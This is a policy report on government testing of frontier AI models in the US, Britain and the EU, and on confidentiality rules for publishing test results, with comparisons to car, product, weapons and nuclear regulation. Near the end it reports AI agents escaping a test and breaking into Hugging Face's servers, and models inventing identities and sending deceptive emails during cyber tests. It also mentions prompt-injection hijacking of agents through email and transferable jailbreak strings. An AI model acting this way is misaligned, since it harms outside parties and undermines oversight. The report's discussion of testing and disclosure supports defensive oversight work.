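These agreements have given CAISI much more access than a customer could get. NIST said in May that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had evaluated leading models that were still unreleased. The companies may have been using some of those models internally, although NIST did not say so. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

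NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period for testing and no penalty for a company that holds a model back. The five companies do not include Meta or any of the Chinese developers whose models CAISI has evaluated.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another voluntary way for the government to get American models early. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

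The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The government's early-access period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

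Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check why a model qualifies. The threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but CAISI has no named role.

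Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use it as the legal basis for a licensing requirement. But Congress could still create one, and agencies keep their powers under other laws.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests, but not to hand over the models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

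### Consent under pressure

By the summer of 2026 it was unclear how voluntary the American system was. CNBC reported in July that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can treat a request as an order even without a formal approval process. The government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year, so other developers had some idea of what could happen to them in a dispute.

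In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to report security incidents and fix the causes. Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting the following week and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

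This kind of pressure can get results faster than a law. But it gives testers no lasting right to obtain a model, and later officials may ask for something different or not ask at all. It also gives companies no equivalent of the hearing that the FDA must offer before it makes a final decision to refuse a drug.

### Britain and the American request

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Developers were still giving AISI access voluntarily in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so money is not the main limit on what it can test.

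In September AISI found that a foreign government could interrupt its access to new models. Anthropic had already announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called the request the second blow to AISI in a month.

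A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible reason to delay a public release if a model can find weaknesses in government computers, but a weaker reason to keep the model from AISI, which had published a joint report with CAISI two months earlier.

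On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If AISI did miss the three models launched on 22 September, the reversal came too late for it to test any of them before deployment.

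A British law might not have prevented this. If Parliament had made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, the companies would have had to choose between a British rule and an American request. AISI would have been in a stronger position, because companies that refused it would have lost sales. But it would have had no practical way to seize a model that its developer kept on computers in the United States.

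### The European Union's power to evaluate

The European Union has this kind of legal power, which Britain and the United States lack. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself. It can do so if the developer's information is not enough to show whether the company is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

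Before evaluating a model, the AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission then sends the developer a request that states the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. It can ask for source code and for access to the model, either through the programming interface that many customers use or by other technical means. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that does not give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

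Under the Act's timetable, these two articles took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software. It did not propose changing this date, so the powers should now be in force. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet, because it does not have to announce an evaluation. EU confidentiality rules would also limit what it could publish afterwards.

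The Commission's power to test models under Article 92 of the AI Act has gaps. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and it largely exempts research and development before that point. A developer that used a model only internally in the United States, or released it only there, could probably argue that Article 92 did not apply. The AI Office also has no duty to test each new model. NHTSA must maintain a programme of comparative information on cars whether or not it suspects a problem with a particular car, whereas Article 92 was written for investigations.

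### State laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and limiting the worst risks from its models.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their own risk assessments. For models they use internally, they must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

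Neither law entitles state officials to run the model. California can penalise a company for a false statement about its risks, but officials have to learn that it is false from an incident, a whistleblower or someone else's tests. The EPA would be in a similar position if it collected carmakers' emissions figures but had no laboratory. California is now interested in requiring audits by outside evaluators (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

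### What the bills in Congress would change

Several members of Congress want to make testing compulsory, but fewer have proposed making the testers publish their results.

| Proposal | Would it compel testing? | Would it require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | Through independent organisations | Of developers' own reports |
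| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, by the Energy Department | Apparently not |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes, by government and third parties | Of developers' disclosures; test results unspecified |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, by government evaluators | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by independent organisations | Unclear |

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) mentions no requirement for developers to submit models or for CAISI to publish results. If the bill contains neither, CAISI would be harder to abolish but would still have to ask developers for access to every closed model.

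Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act that same month. It would make developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks explaining how they decide whether a model poses a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could be liable for up to $1 million a day if they broke the safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included provisions on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

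In July the draft's six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks, and the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. Developers could redact their reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, according to the official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The public versions would therefore resemble system cards, but with legal penalties attached. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

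A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the government itself the right to test frontier AI models. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to take part. The department could demand material such as a model's code and weights, and a company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme's findings are meant to inform Congress and the agencies, and the bill does not appear to require a public report on each model. In September the senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

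Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published a framework in October that has no legislative text yet. Under it, NIST would set standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. An aide suggested that government experts might handle tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. Developers would have to disclose potential risks publicly, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) does not mention a duty to publish the testers' findings. The aide said the penalties were still undecided.

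The two newest proposals would go further. In November three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, including models that are never released. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act and prefer SAFE, partly because the government would do the testing. They discuss who would test and who could block a release, but don't mention any duty on the testers to publish their results.

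If Congress passed one of these bills without such a duty, the law could greatly increase what the government knows but give the public little new information. The 1972 law on crash ratings took nearly the opposite approach, starting with what buyers should be told.

### The case for voluntary access and the case against

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. The American and British institutes published their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within four months of the companies' August 2024 agreements. The EU's power to evaluate models took effect two years after the AI Act entered into force, and Hashim and colleagues expect most of the SAFE AI Act to take 18 months to apply if it passes. Developers could release several generations of models during delays this long.

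A willing developer may also give better access than a reluctant one. A tester needs the right settings, enough computing power, a version with some safeguards turned off, and engineers who can explain odd results. A law can require some of this, but a company that expects a penalty has reason to answer through its lawyers and supply only what the law specifies. Voluntary access has also let AISI test American models that might be hard to obtain under British law.

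Opponents of compulsion also worry about its effect on innovation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. This objection is stronger against licensing than against testing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for an official decision, but a law could let a tester examine a model without letting the tester delay its launch.

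The main argument against voluntary access is that the developer controls whether and on what terms its models are tested. It can offer one model and withhold another, or provide a model so late that testers have only a few days. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, and careful companies may resent being tested when a rival can opt out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI has published findings about closed models. But developers do choose the auditors they have to hire by 31 December, unless the White House also controls the choice.

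Much of the disagreement depends on how developers would behave if a test threatened a valuable launch. The public record so far doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how often developers have refused CAISI or AISI, or limited a test. The September episode doesn't settle it either, because the request to hold the models back came from a government.

A regulator with the legal power to obtain a model can still seek the developer's cooperation. Under Article 92, the AI Office can ask a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, before requesting access to the model. The developer may share more in that dialogue if it knows that the Office can require access.

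## When an agency may or must withhold results

A tester that has obtained a model may still be unable to publish what it finds, because the findings may contain a company's business secrets or details that could help someone do harm. Officials often give both reasons at once, but the first protects the developer from its rivals, while the second protects the public from criminals and hostile governments. A tester that leaves the wording of a jailbreak out of its report to protect the public can still name the model, even if the developer would rather it didn't.

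### Business secrets in American law

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The Act covers what they learn by examining a company's operations as well as what they read in its documents. Violators can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. Prosecutions are very rare, but few officials want to disclose information that the Act might cover.

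The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request government records, with nine exemptions under which an agency may refuse. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. Courts have held that the Trade Secrets Act also covers nearly all of this information, and that Act forbids officials to release it unless another law or a regulation authorises them to.

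The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm, which the shops' evidence failed to show. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement by six votes to three. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

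An agency can therefore affect whether information is confidential by what it tells companies beforehand. The Justice Department's guidance after the ruling says that a company generally can't expect confidentiality if the agency indicated, when the company submitted the information, that it would publish it. NIST, for example, tells face-recognition companies that it will publish their scores.

Exemption 4 also protects only what an agency obtains from someone else. If a developer gives CAISI a description of how it trained a model, the exemption probably covers it. But CAISI itself produces the model's score on a cyberattack test, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the score. A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), when it refused to let the Federal Reserve use Exemption 4 to hide details of its own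 emergency loans to banks. The distinction is less clear when a test result reveals something the company supplied in confidence, such as the design of a hidden safety filter.

A different law can let a government laboratory withhold even results it produces itself. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory must keep the company's secrets, and for up to five years it may also withhold joint results that would have been confidential if the company had supplied them. Five years is a long time for a frontier model. NIST used such agreements for members of its AI safety consortium, but it described its 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. It is unclear whether the five-year protection applies to any of CAISI's tests.

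### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code, as well as investigations and national security. Although the article covers both kinds of secrecy, an official could apply them separately, removing source code from a report to protect the developer and attack instructions to protect the public.

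The article's confidentiality rules preserve the authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings, which should help the AI Office if it finds an urgent danger. The article doesn't say how much detail a warning may contain or require authorities to publish ordinary evaluations. The EU's highest court has rejected a general presumption that drug-trial reports are confidential, but it has not decided how far that reasoning applies to AI evaluations.

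### Warning the manufacturer before the public

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tests products such as toys, heaters and cots in its own laboratory, but it can't publish a result about a named product as freely as NHTSA can. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act usually requires it to send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before releasing information that would identify the company. It must consider the company's comments and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If the company objects but the Commission still wants to publish, the Commission must normally give another five days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to block the release.

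The rule applies to FOIA requests too. In 1974 two consumer groups asked the Commission for reports of accidents with television sets, and the manufacturers sued to stop the release. Six years after the request, the Supreme Court held in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980) that the Commission had to follow section 6(b) before releasing the reports.

There is a decent case for giving manufacturers notice before publication. In 1973 the Commission mistakenly put a Wisconsin company's toys on a list of banned products after the company had fixed them, and the company lost much of its business. If the company had seen the list beforehand, it could have pointed out the mistake.

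A delay of 15 or 20 days is also fairly short. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 nine days after completing the assessment, so a 15-day notice would have delayed them by less than a week. Delays can be much longer when a company and the Commission argue about the wording of a warning or the terms of a recall. Companies must report dangerous defects to the Commission, but section 6(b) generally keeps those reports secret until the company agrees to release them, accepts a settlement or faces a formal complaint. This gives the company some bargaining power over when the public learns of the danger.

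In *Hazardous Waits* (2008), the consumer group Public Citizen tried to measure the delays using 46 cases in which the Commission had fined companies for reporting hazards late. The Commission took an average of 209 days to warn the public after learning of a hazard. Disputed cases like these probably took longer than most. Investigations and recall negotiations also took up some of the time, so section 6(b) can't account for all 209 days.

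Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper, shows more clearly what the secrecy can hide. On 5 April 2019 the Commission and the company issued a warning that cited ten deaths since 2015. Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32 deaths, using data that the Commission had mistakenly sent it with the product names included. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that week.

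The Commission can shorten the notice if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require less notice. In April 2021 it warned parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had killed one child, over the company's objections. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill 18 days later.

In 2008 Congress also created a public database of safety complaints and exempted those complaints from section 6(b). The Commission must generally post an eligible complaint within ten business days of sending it to the manufacturer. It can therefore publish a parent's unverified complaint about a named product sooner than its own laboratory test results.

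### Secret weapons and a public report

A Pentagon test office publishes findings about some of the most secret products the government buys. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the military services would judge their own weapons honestly. The services still run most of the tests, with soldiers, sailors and pilots using the weapons in realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans for major weapons, sends staff to observe and reports on whether the weapons worked.

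The law requires the director to report to Congress every year. If the report is classified, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version, which the office posts online. The public edition names each weapon. The 2023 edition, for example, reported that F-35 fighters were available to fly only about half the time, against a target of 65%. That figure was useful to taxpayers and embarrassing for the programme, but an enemy could learn little from it about how to shoot down an F-35. Details of the aircraft's radar or its resistance to jamming could go in the classified version.

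Officials can also use this arrangement to hide findings that are merely embarrassing. For 2021 the office produced a third version, marked "controlled unclassified information", with details that it left out of the public one. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained and published the restricted F-35 chapter, arguing that the public needed the omitted facts to judge a very expensive aircraft. Its complaint is stronger because the office had not classified these passages. Some unclassified details can help an enemy when combined, but that doesn't justify removing a whole discussion of the aircraft's faults.

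In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress said the office would be unable to supervise many tests properly. The law still requires the annual report, but with half the staff the office will probably have less to include in it.

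No law requires a public version of the NSA's classified tests of frontier models, but the Pentagon's example suggests one would be possible. An unclassified page could list each model and whether its cyber abilities had passed a danger threshold, while the tasks and the threshold stayed secret.

### Security findings at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has varied how much it discloses about weaknesses at nuclear power plants. Its inspectors examine both safety equipment and defences against attack, and they grade their findings by colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most. In August 2004, worried about terrorists, the NRC stopped publishing security findings on its website but continued to publish findings about pumps, valves and other safety equipment.

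The policy had a sensible reason. A report of a blind spot in a particular plant's fence could directly help an attacker before the plant had time to move the fence. But the policy also hid whether a plant had any security problem, so people living nearby could not tell a well-guarded plant from a poorly guarded one.

The NRC partly reversed itself in 2006, when it began publishing the cover letters of its security inspection reports. The letters show whether inspectors found a problem and broadly whether it was more serious than green, but they don't describe it. Before they leave, inspectors make sure the plant has corrected the problem or added a temporary protection, such as extra guards. Since 2005, Congress has also required the NRC to report each year, in classified and unclassified versions, on exercises in which mock attackers try to break into plants.

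Residents can learn from these summaries that a problem existed, but not whether the regulator missed one. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC had received a written warning months earlier but had failed to confirm it. It sent a special inspection team only after a television station obtained the video.

### The August 2026 framework

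The White House's unpublished framework sets terms for testing frontier models and apparently contains no results, but it may affect whether the public ever sees any. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for models given to the government early. Since *Argus Leader*, a government promise of privacy can strengthen a company's claim that its information is confidential. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials have already promised to keep some findings secret.

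Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings with AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition, and it excludes open-weight models. During the review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean that a developer would have to limit its own staff's use of the model. That would be a large restriction for a voluntary programme, and it shows why people wanted to read the text.

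The administration's defenders gave two reasons for secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them. NHTSA, for example, publishes its crash-test plans years ahead and then changes them. National security is a better reason for hiding some parts than for hiding everything. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

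A benchmark needs some protection because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities most worried American officials. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the attack tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, to tell developers whether to expect a review. Developers might try to stay just under the screen's threshold, so officials would have to update it. They could publish the time limits and the rules for choosing early users without creating that problem.

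Secrecy also has a commercial effect apart from protecting trade secrets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the AI review framework, while officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Open-weight developers may escape the reviews, but some feared that customers would prefer models that appear to have government approval, according to Nolan.

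The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) said it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question had become urgent for AISI in September, when American officials asked companies to hold back new models.

### The lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It also wanted to know who was taking part and what legal authority the government was using. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) said the group was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The complaint relied partly on a White House official's remark to Axios in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified but the administration felt no need to share it widely.

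The group asked for a court order to speed up its FOIA request because developers release new models every few weeks or months. Responses usually take much longer. The federal government received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

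The White House science office's first response came quickly, but nearly all of the 132 pages it had released by 15 September were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them apart from the names of two officials involved. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

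Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. An index sent with the refusal describes each record.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal advice |
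| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved early users | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because FOIA's security exemption covers only properly classified information. Both could be true, since an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter procedures, but the government would have to explain the change to a judge. The claim about internal advice also looks doubtful for the framework itself. Courts usually protect the discussion before a decision but not the final rules an agency applies, and officials had already reviewed these rules with companies. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome.

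The 28 messages involve both kinds of secrecy. They identify organisations that the government had cleared to use a powerful model early. The government says the names came from the developers' confidential customer lists, so Exemption 4 plausibly covers them. Hackers might also attack those organisations to reach the model. Neither reason would prevent the government from publishing its criteria for choosing the organisations.

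Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. The refusal came 12 weeks after the original request. A report on a particular model could easily be out of date by the time a requester won its release.

### A serious weakness with no fix

If a government tester finds a reliable way around the safeguards of a named model that millions of people use, and the developer has no fix ready, the developer has a weak claim to keep the result confidential for commercial reasons. The tester discovered the flaw itself, and a customer might have found it too. Publishing the flaw may reduce the developer's sales, but that does not make it a trade secret. The developer would have a better claim if the tester's report described its unpublished code or how its filters work, or if the tester had agreed not to publish.

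Danger to the public is a serious reason to withhold some details, at least for a time. Software security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. If the company fixes it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Since July 2025, the team has also announced which company and product are affected and when the deadline falls, within about a week of reporting a flaw. This gives attackers little help but makes it hard for the company to hide the problem.

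A government tester could adapt the method to AI along the following lines.

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| The model and version, and the fact that it has a serious weakness | Within a week of telling the developer |
| Steps customers can take to protect themselves | At once |
| The type of misuse, if only the developer can prevent it | After a fix or a fixed deadline |
| The success rate and the expert effort needed | After a fix or a fixed deadline |
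| A general account of the method | After a fix, once other developers have checked their models |
| Working attack prompts and dangerous answers | Never |

The best time to publish a result depends on who can act on it. If outsiders can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in its email, a company that uses the agent needs to know immediately, because it can cut off the agent's access to email the same day. If criminals can make a model help with a biological weapon, most customers can do nothing about it, so an early public description has less benefit and more risk. The tester should still immediately tell the developer and any agency that could respond.

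Criminals would learn fairly little from a notice that one model has an unspecified weakness, because AISI has already said that it found weaknesses in every system it tested. Even a brief notice might encourage them to look for the weakness, but the exact method is much more useful to them and may also work on rival models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models sometimes worked on closed ones too. A tester should therefore warn other developers privately before describing the method, even if the first developer has fixed its own model.

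For a closed model, 90 days is probably too long, because the developer can protect every customer by changing a filter on its own computers, without waiting for anyone to install an update. A 30-day deadline, with a short extension for a developer that is close to a fix, would be better. If the developer has no fix when the time runs out, the tester should publish the type of misuse and the effort an attack takes, but keep the method secret for as long as it could help someone cause mass harm.

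An open-weight model needs a different rule. People can keep using old copies whatever the developer does, so withholding a finding until every copy is fixed could mean never publishing it. The tester can instead publish the finding promptly and withhold the working attack, much as CAISI did when it reported that GLM-5.2 would help build software exploits.

Recent incidents show that testers and developers can publish quite a lot about named models before they fully understand a problem. By 6 August, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests the month before, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. AISI could not yet fully explain the behaviour, but it described what the models had done, which included inventing identities and sending deceptive emails. On 26 August, OpenAI published a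 37-page report about AI agents that had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The report explained why the safeguards had failed and listed planned fixes, and two outside groups published their own analysis the same day, as Protect Democracy told the court.

Those disclosures were easier to make than publishing a working jailbreak for a public model would be, because a reader could use the jailbreak from an ordinary account. Readers could not simply repeat the disclosed events that way, since AISI had deliberately turned off some of the models' cyber safeguards and OpenAI's agents were running inside the company.

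## Who pays the testers and who can stop a report

Independence needs two definitions, because a tester can be free of the companies whose products it tests and still take orders from the politicians in office. A tester is independent of companies if they can't influence what it tests, finds or publishes. It is independent of the government of the day if the people in office can't stop or alter a finding because it is unwelcome. A tester that gets most of its money from the companies whose products it tests can still publish findings that they and the politicians dislike.

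CAISI doesn't charge developers, but officials were able to pause its reports by issuing an instruction. Drug companies provide most of the funding for the FDA's drug reviewers, but the law requires the agency to post its approval files regardless of what the companies or the White House prefer.

| Tester | Who pays | Who could stop or delay a report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash ratings | Taxpayers | Congress, through the law or the budget; officials can delay new tests |
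| Euro NCAP | Its members, and carmakers for some tests | The members together |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | The insurers |
| FDA drug reviews | Mostly drug companies | Congress; officials can delay documents that no law requires |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Commerce Department and White House officials |
| AISI | British taxpayers | British ministers |

Developers pay neither CAISI nor AISI for tests, but they have some influence over both because they can withhold unreleased models.

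### What a published result costs

The American crash ratings programme has a small budget. NHTSA (2025) requested $5.8 million for it for fiscal year 2026, down from $6.5 million in 2025 and $7.8 million in 2024. This pays for cars, laboratories and work on new tests, but not for NHTSA's own staff. The programme had about $10 million a year in President Obama's second term and eight full-time staff in 2021, according to *The US Invented Life Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a Vice article reposted by Kids and Cars.

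NHTSA chose 37 vehicles to test for model year 2025. Dividing the 2025 budget by 37 gives about $175,000 per vehicle. Adding the cost of eight staff, at a guessed $200,000 each, would raise that to about $218,000. Because unchanged models keep their old ratings, testing those 37 vehicles brought coverage to about 87% of the new fleet.

For model year 2021, NHTSA had planned to test 45 new models and cover about 89% of the fleet. The programme has therefore lost a good deal of money and some tests, but not much coverage. Coverage may still fall. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows that Congress cut the wider rulemaking budget, which includes the ratings, by 18% for 2026. It also shows the agency's staff falling from 782 in 2025 to a planned 544 in 2027, although some of those leaving are moving to another part of the transport department.

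Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, Roll Call reported. CAISI published five reports on named models between October 2025 and September 2026, which works out at $2 million each, or about eleven times the cost of a crash-tested car. But CAISI doesn't publish reports on most of its tests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it spent $10 million a year from its first published test in November 2024 until then, each evaluation cost an average of at most $375,000. The testing itself cost less, because the money also pays for guidance and standards. Most of the gap between cars and AI in cost per published result therefore comes from how rarely CAISI publishes, rather than from how much it spends on each test.

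AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News, so it is roughly $80 million. AISI published at least eight sets of findings on named models between November 2025 and October 2026, which works out to at most $10 million per set. That figure is a poor measure of efficiency because the budget also pays for research, pooled trend data and confidential tests. But it suggests that a bigger budget doesn't by itself produce many more public results.

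CAISI still has good reasons to want more money. Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He said that was too little for all the work the centre would have to do, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount.

### Insurers, ministries and motoring clubs

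The insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pay claims when people crash, so they gain from safer cars and have little reason to rate any carmaker's cars too generously. But they care about repair bills as well as injuries, and might prefer tests of the crashes that cost them most.

Euro NCAP, a non-profit, spreads control more widely. Its members include the transport authorities of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, along with motoring clubs and consumer groups. If one minister objected to a result and withdrew their country, the other members could carry on.

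Carmakers and their suppliers can't join Euro NCAP, but a carmaker can pay to have its own model tested. This gives carmakers some influence over which cars get ratings but none over the method, and a model can still score badly if its maker paid for the test.

### Do user fees bias a regulator?

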